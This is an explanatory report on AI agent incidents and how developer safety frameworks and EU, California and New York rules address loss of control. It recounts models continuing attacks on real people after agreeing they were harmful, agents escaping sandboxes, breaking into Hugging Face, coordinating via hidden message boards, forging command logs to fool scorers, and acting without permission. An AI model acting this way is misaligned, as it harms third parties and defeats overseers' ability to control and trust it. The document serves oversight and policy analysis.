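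AISI tested this explanation in a follow-up published in October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

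Mythos 5 sometimes mistook a real target for a simulated one, but never the reverse. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue.

One-sided mistakes alone don't prove this. A model that has met mostly simulated targets in training has good reason to guess that the next one is simulated, and it may take a statement that the target is real as part of the exercise. But a misunderstanding of the scope is a poor explanation for the runs in which the model went ahead after agreeing that an attack would cause harm, although it may explain others.

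The evidence is consistent with Mythos 5 giving too much weight to finishing its task. That is still unintended goal pursuit, but none of the evidence shows that Mythos 5 wanted to harm anybody. Clearer instructions should help an agent that has misunderstood its limits, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes ignored a narrower scope, and Mythos 5 continued after learning that its target was real. AISI is therefore adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

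## Resource acquisition and autonomy in the developers' own safety frameworks

The UK institute can publish what Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra did in its tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves how to respond, under rules set out in their safety frameworks. These frameworks specify what a model has to be able to do, or tend to do, before the developer must add new safeguards. In 2023, both companies included a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself among these criteria. Neither company's current framework treats those abilities alone as enough to require new safeguards.

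### Anthropic: from a replication test to a written argument

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Early signs of autonomous replication could move a model up to the third level, where Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights more strongly and limit its use more tightly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

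For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a number. A model crossed the boundary if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. A model that only just managed this, and always failed the other tasks, would succeed in:

0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

of its attempts. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a critique from a think tank, objected that this boundary is hard to express as a risk to society. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when it goes from passing 49% of the tasks to passing 51%. But anyone with the model and the tasks could repeat the test and get a yes or a no.

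Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but no automatic upgrade. The new version also changed the test to whether a model could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

Anthropic explains the change in the policy's changelog. It had chosen replication partly to have a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that the abilities it had first considered did not call for the third level's safeguards. In the same version, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because such models might improve faster than people could evaluate them. A model that automates AI research could also help build successors that replicate easily, so the research threshold covers some of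 the same danger at an earlier stage.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026. The latest version is 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern what AI systems might do on their own, and neither depends on whether a model can copy itself or obtain money and servers.

One covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy's main example is an AI system that is used inside an AI company and manipulates how its successors are trained.

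The other covers automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, a doubled year would bring:

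9 × 9 = 81

So the improvement would have to be 81-fold, not 18-fold. The July revision specifies that this test measures the actual pace of progress, not how much AI contributed to it. Suppose other obstacles would have slowed progress to threefold a year, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 = 9, but ninefold progress would not meet the second test.

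Anthropic promises much less in this policy than it did in the first version. For misaligned systems, it commits to describing their capabilities, their propensities and its own monitoring in risk reports every three to six months. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace.

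Anthropic commits to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The policy leaves the decision open when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which may be most of the time.

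### How Anthropic applied the tests to Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5

In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the older policy's research threshold. If it had, the company would have had to identify in writing the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But in the system card, the report of test results published with the model, the company acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The judgement also depended on more subjective assessments than the company would have liked.

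Anthropic wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the company could examine the danger without first settling an almost unanswerable question about the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applied the newer test to Mythos 5 and to a second model that it calls Model 2. It argues by a chain of claims, which include the following:

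- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly
- the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low
- severe misalignment that is unknown and affects the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely"
- if such misalignment exists all the same, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe

The last two claims show that the argument depends mainly on the model not being thoroughly misaligned, because Anthropic has limited confidence that its monitors and sandboxes would stop such a model. The evidence that the model is not thoroughly misaligned comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and an alignment assessment. The strongest conclusion from any one of these sources is that such misalignment is "unlikely".

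Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that training produced hidden misalignment, and that the alignment assessment would miss it a quarter of the time. If the model passes, the remaining chance is:

(0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

If the model usually recognises the assessment and behaves well for it, so that the assessment misses the problem 90% of the time, the answer becomes:

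(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic itself lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A low expected risk of catastrophe is also compatible with a lot of bad behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. An agent can do that, and cause a control incident, without coming close to sabotage that endangers the world. Anthropic's threshold is therefore a poor guide to the risk of stolen passwords and rented servers that most operators have to worry about.

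### OpenAI: autonomy moves to a research category

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", on 18 December 2023. "Model autonomy" was one of its four main risk categories, and the category's definition included resource acquisition. A model could reach the High level by surviving attempts to shut it down after being told to pursue an open-ended goal of acquiring resources, starting with little more than a small bank deposit. A model that could survive and replicate profitably on its own would be at the Critical level. OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained High after safeguards, or continue to develop one whose risk remained Critical.

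An early commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, praised the framework's general approach but objected that its thresholds were too high. The autonomy category illustrates the problem. A model at the High level can already resist being switched off, so a developer that waits for this result before acting has little room for error.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, removed autonomy from the main categories. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Autonomous replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but which doesn't by itself require safeguards.

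*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons. The company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo, and the research categories do not yet meet all of these tests. The replication category also excludes harm that a model causes with capabilities OpenAI already tracks, so an agent that copies itself across the internet by hacking would count mainly as a cybersecurity problem.

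OpenAI, like Anthropic, takes its rivals' actions into account. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. At that stage, OpenAI's framework did not yet require the safeguards for the High level if a model had reached only that level. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly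 20% more computing power.

Version 2 remained in use during this time. In September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, which shows that a threshold a company sets for itself can constrain it. But the designation was a judgement about what Astra can do, and the framework has no comparable level for how often a model oversteps its instructions.

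OpenAI nevertheless stopped a release later that month for roughly that reason. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer holding back a model because of a propensity. Outsiders can't tell how much worse the results had to be to stop this release, or whether the same results would stop the next one.

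OpenAI's changes since then go beyond a new threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. The last test targets the kind of message board that OpenAI's agents built in July.

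### Google DeepMind: can the model undermine human control?

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Later versions replaced this with levels for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, which could include deceiving the people in charge.

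A model reaches the first of these levels if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in response. At the second level, such monitoring is no longer enough, and Google treats how to respond as a research question.

This concerns the ability behind resource acquisition rather than a list of what an agent might acquire. It would cover an agent that secretly collects passwords without copying itself, if it hides well enough, but not a clumsy agent that openly rents twenty servers.

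Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, calls the levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had also added protocols for models that could speed up AI research and might, if misaligned, interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

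The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. It merges the misalignment levels with those for AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update. The analysis describes the update as an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for still relying on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability.

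### Whether replication should have kept its place

The companies have a good argument that replication is a poor trigger by itself. A copy of a model does no harm merely by existing, and its danger depends on what else it can do. Later evidence supports Anthropic's view that its first threshold was too low. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another model on weakly defended servers in most of its runs, but few people would conclude from this alone that a catastrophe was close.

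The strongest argument against giving replication less weight is that a developer can withdraw a model that gives bad medical advice but can't recall copies running on other people's machines. Replication therefore seems to meet OpenAI's test of irreversible harm better than many of the capabilities OpenAI tracks. It is also hard to dispute that replication is measurable, because the UK institute published RepliBench in the same month as OpenAI's framework. Models' scores on RepliBench then rose sharply while the developers were giving replication less weight.

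The old triggers were crude, but losing them also has a practical downside, because they made each company check whether a model could get money, servers and credentials. The thresholds for hacking and research automation only partly cover this. A model could be mediocre at both and still be good at opening accounts and persuading people to pay it.

A checkpoint like the one Anthropic had in 2024 addresses much of this. It requires the company to look more closely, without treating replication as a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic's current list of thresholds no longer includes that checkpoint.

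### Arguing for safety before training continues

On 28 September 2026, a week after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI proposed requiring evidence of safety at an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

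Safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, whether to meet their own rules or to satisfy a regulator. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to training, before there is a finished product to examine. OpenAI's agents built their first message board during training runs, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

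According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the argument would rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring:

| Part of the argument | What OpenAI proposes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check the training tasks by hand and with agents, and penalise attempts to exploit them | Training that rewards cheating |
| Containment | Let versions of the model from the current run attack the sandbox and every service it can reach, such as an internet cache | An escape through an approved service, like the package store in July |
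| Monitoring | Keep transcripts that nobody can rewrite, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert goes off | Forged records, and staff who let a test continue after an alert |

Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to explain why these measures are enough together. This is difficult because one measure can weaken another. If a model loses points only for the cheating that graders notice, training may teach it to cheat unnoticed. This problem led the US agencies to recommend "training-safe recovery". OpenAI partly addresses it by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't reward innocent-sounding reasoning. The model could still learn to conceal its actions.

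The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not models that company staff or customers are already using. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can emerge with each generation of models, making it hard to bring the arguments up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It is difficult to judge from a description of the process whether they would persuade anyone outside the company.

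### What somebody outside the company can check

A developer is best placed to test an unreleased model, and it can change its rules within days of an incident. It can also do more than its framework requires. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay.

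The same company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. Precise rules limit this freedom. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, a lapse it could identify only because its policy required tests every three months. Breaches are harder to identify when a rule requires a strong argument. Two competent people can read the August risk report and disagree about whether its argument is strong, and the policy gives the final decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer.

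Outside review could narrow the gap, but Anthropic promises a full review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Separately, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

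OpenAI said in November that it wants common safety standards because it has to make costly decisions about safety without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable ones. It proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. To cross the first, they would have to prove that they can reliably monitor the model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

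OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4 on average has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the average probability rises to 1/2.

The measure looks objective, but models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models give the same page the same total probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. One has divided the page into 100 pieces and the other into 50:

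100 pieces: 2^(100/100) = 2

50 pieces: 2^(100/50) = 4

The second model looks half as good, although both predicted the page equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Perplexity reflects general capability, so a developer could at most use it to decide when to test for resource acquisition.

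A body that ran the same tasks on every company's models, with the same scaffold and scoring, would avoid the first of these problems. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards organisation for early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. To check whether a model has reached an autonomy threshold, it would need access to unreleased models and their training records. Its verdicts would also have to bind the companies that pay for it.

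## Loss of control in the EU code of practice and California's frontier AI law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. In the EU and California, the law now also requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model, and to report certain incidents to the authorities. EU rules define loss of control by what people can no longer do with the model. In California, the risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would exceed a certain number of casualties or amount of damage.

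### From a recital to a code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, impose no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists dangers that international work on AI had already identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Another part of the recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes systemic risk as depending partly on a model's autonomy and access to tools.

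Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

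Because "assess and mitigate" is vague, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Thirteen prominent scientists led the eleven-month drafting process, and more than 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but CSET expected regulators to assume that a company following the code also complies with the Act, which is a good reason to sign. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

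### What loss of control means in the code

The code's third chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its next sentence lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. By this definition, a model that copies itself to another server has not escaped control if its developer can still find and delete the copy. People could also lose control of a model that never copies itself, for example because it falsifies the logs they rely on.

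Much depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI could presumably have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time if it had known what they were doing, but it took nine days to find out. A narrow reading would say OpenAI had the ability all along, while a broader one would say nobody can reliably direct agents whose activity they don't know about. The broader reading seems better, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

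The code also lists sources of risk that a provider must consider, in three groups: capabilities, propensities, and affordances and other circumstances. The table gives the entries most relevant to an agent that might rent servers without permission.

| Source of risk | Relevant entries in the code |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, using tools, evading oversight, self-replicating |
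| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", lawlessness, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and circumstances | Access to tools and computing power, level of human oversight, poor infrastructure security |

None of the lists includes acquiring resources. Power-seeking is the closest entry, but the code puts the term in quotation marks and leaves it out of the glossary. Computing power appears only as something a model has access to, not something it might take. The code describes lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position. That would cover an agent that logs in with a stranger's password, but probably not one that overspends on its operator's own card.

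The lists are explicitly not exhaustive, so providers can also test for unrequested purchases, but no specific instruction requires them to.

### From identification to a decision

A provider must complete at least one full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. Loss of control is one of four risks that every provider must examine, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A provider therefore can't leave out loss of control by arguing that it is unlikely. The provider then writes scenarios. After July 2026, an obvious one would be that agents given impossible tasks find each other, share passwords and break into another company.

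The provider then evaluates the model, including through open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must try to prevent the model from underperforming on purpose. The code suggests 20 working days are enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

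The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what went into the model and what came out. Five is very few for rare behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs. The chance of finding at least one such run among five random ones would be:

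1 − (1 − 0.082)⁵ ≈ 0.35

About two times out of three, the sample would show no problem. The provider must also submit any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but it makes the first judgement about which transcripts do. The AI Office can ask for more random samples.

The provider then compares the results with risk tiers that it must define in advance. For loss of control, it can't use a looser criterion instead. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. However, CSET points out that providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The tiers also don't have to cover propensities, so a provider could follow the code without any tier for acting without permission, even though OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did this too often.

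The decision must include a safety margin for errors in testing. Suppose a provider sets a tier at 50% success on a set of replication tasks, and its model scores 42%. The UK institute raised a model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the scaffold. A similar gain would take the provider's model to about 52%, so a provider with a ten-point margin would treat the model as having already reached the tier.

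If the risk is unacceptable, the provider can't go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The code's suggestions include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, gradually giving more users access, and using tools that identify AI agents and monitor them for incidents.

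The code's security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Providers must use sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying out its own weights, and must restrict and check the software that can access those weights. They must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. The code's example is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot, which is the problem that the US agencies' "training-safe recovery" is meant to address.

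### Reporting a serious incident

The code gives providers different deadlines for an initial report, depending on what their model helped to cause:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

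The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved on 20 July 2026, so under the five-day rule it had until 25 July to report. That deadline fell two weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The provider then updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

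The cybersecurity entry is important for AI agents because the Act itself defines a serious incident only as an event that leads to death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or an infringement of fundamental rights. Without the code, a company might argue that it did not have to report a break-in that damaged nothing.

The EU code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. Providers must consider them in their risk assessments, and a near miss can require a provider to update its report on the model. Incident reports include near misses only as background to a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore not learn for months that an agent found an administrator's password but did not use it.

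### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists its powers. The Commission can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage produces the higher figure once turnover exceeds:

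€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission gets access to a model and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

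The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th. The Commission asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft "by humans or AI", as its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, put it in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked about outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

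The letters' legal force is less clear. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that the Commission titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but requests to providers of general-purpose models are legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. Euractiv reports that the Commission would first repeat an unanswered request and could then impose a fine. A company that kept refusing would therefore risk a penalty, whereas nobody had to answer NIST's request of January 2026.

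Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had replied. In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

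Virkkunen confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it never starts for incidents the company misses.

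In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

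That argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public and powered nearly all the other attackers. The code's signatories also accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope, so the case for penalising a company over a model it never released looks weaker.

### The missing harmonised standard

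The code is a temporary solution. EU law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply. Soder and Prović note that writing them can take years, far longer than the timetable for general-purpose models allowed.

No harmonised standard appears to have replaced the code by December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists late standards as one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring staff, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those standards cover a different part of the Act, and the postponement doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models. But the delay suggests that developers will use the code for some time. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter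 recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify what level of risk developers must treat as too high.

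California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

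The third kind could describe the July break-in quite well, but the damage would have had to be far greater. Theft is the closest SB 53 comes to mentioning resource acquisition. An agent that empties a stranger's account to pay for servers could commit something like theft. It is less clear whether one that uses its operator's card against the operator's wishes does. The question has little practical importance for most operators, because reaching the $1 billion threshold would take about 250,000 weekend server rentals at $3,960 each, all as part of a single incident.

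A framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use because it explicitly covers unreleased models.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
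- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk

A single injury is enough for the third kind, which has no 50-person threshold. The fourth kind requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception.

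In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own commands, which might have been an incident of the fourth kind. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests doesn't obviously apply. But the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this was not deception of the developer. It could also argue that small trials of forged commands did not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Both arguments are plausible, so a company could decide in good faith not to report an event that safety researchers would want to know about.

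Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

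New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The broader version that legislators passed in June 2025 treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 appears to differ mainly by adding independent audits of large developers, which could find incidents that a developer had missed or chosen not to report.

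### How the texts compare

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm occur first? | Not for the risk assessment. A reportable incident needs a serious breach, disruption or other harm | Not for the framework. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident need death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much as in California |
| Does the text name resource acquisition? | No. "Power-seeking" is closest | No. Theft is closest | No |
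| Who must be told, and how soon? | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |

By contrast, the US agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident requires no harm and covers unauthorised financial transactions.

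If all three deadlines had applied to the evidence that OpenAI found on 20 July, the company would have had to report by 23 July in New York, 25 July in Brussels and 4 August in California. The New York and California dates assume that the break-in counted as a critical safety incident, which is doubtful because nobody was hurt.

The reports these rules require also go only to the authorities, so Hugging Face would not have received one. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to warn people it has harmed.

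### Broad wording or precise thresholds

Soder and Prović write that when technology changes fast, very specific rules may be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

The strongest reason for broad wording is that legislators can't predict what agents will do. Nobody drafting a law in 2024 would have thought to mention agents that build a message board in a package store. The EU's definition can still cover them because it depends on whether people can direct and stop the model, whereas a list of forbidden acts would have needed an amendment. Broad wording also allows a regulator to act on warning signs, such as when agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store in June 2026 but had not injured anyone or caused anywhere near a billion dollars in damage.

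Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to 5 to 15 providers. By July 2025, about 33 models were above the 10²⁵ threshold, according to Soder and Prović. The drafting experts cited estimates of hundreds within a few years.

But a company that faces a fine of 3% of its turnover deserves to know in advance what it must do, and it is hard to tell when people can no longer "reliably" direct a model. Two honest providers could report the same event differently, or only one might report it. A precise rule also helps a small regulator, because it is much easier to prove that a report arrived on day 16 than that a risk assessment was inadequate.

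California's thresholds are less precise than they look, however. They state how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model will cause $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is:

0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

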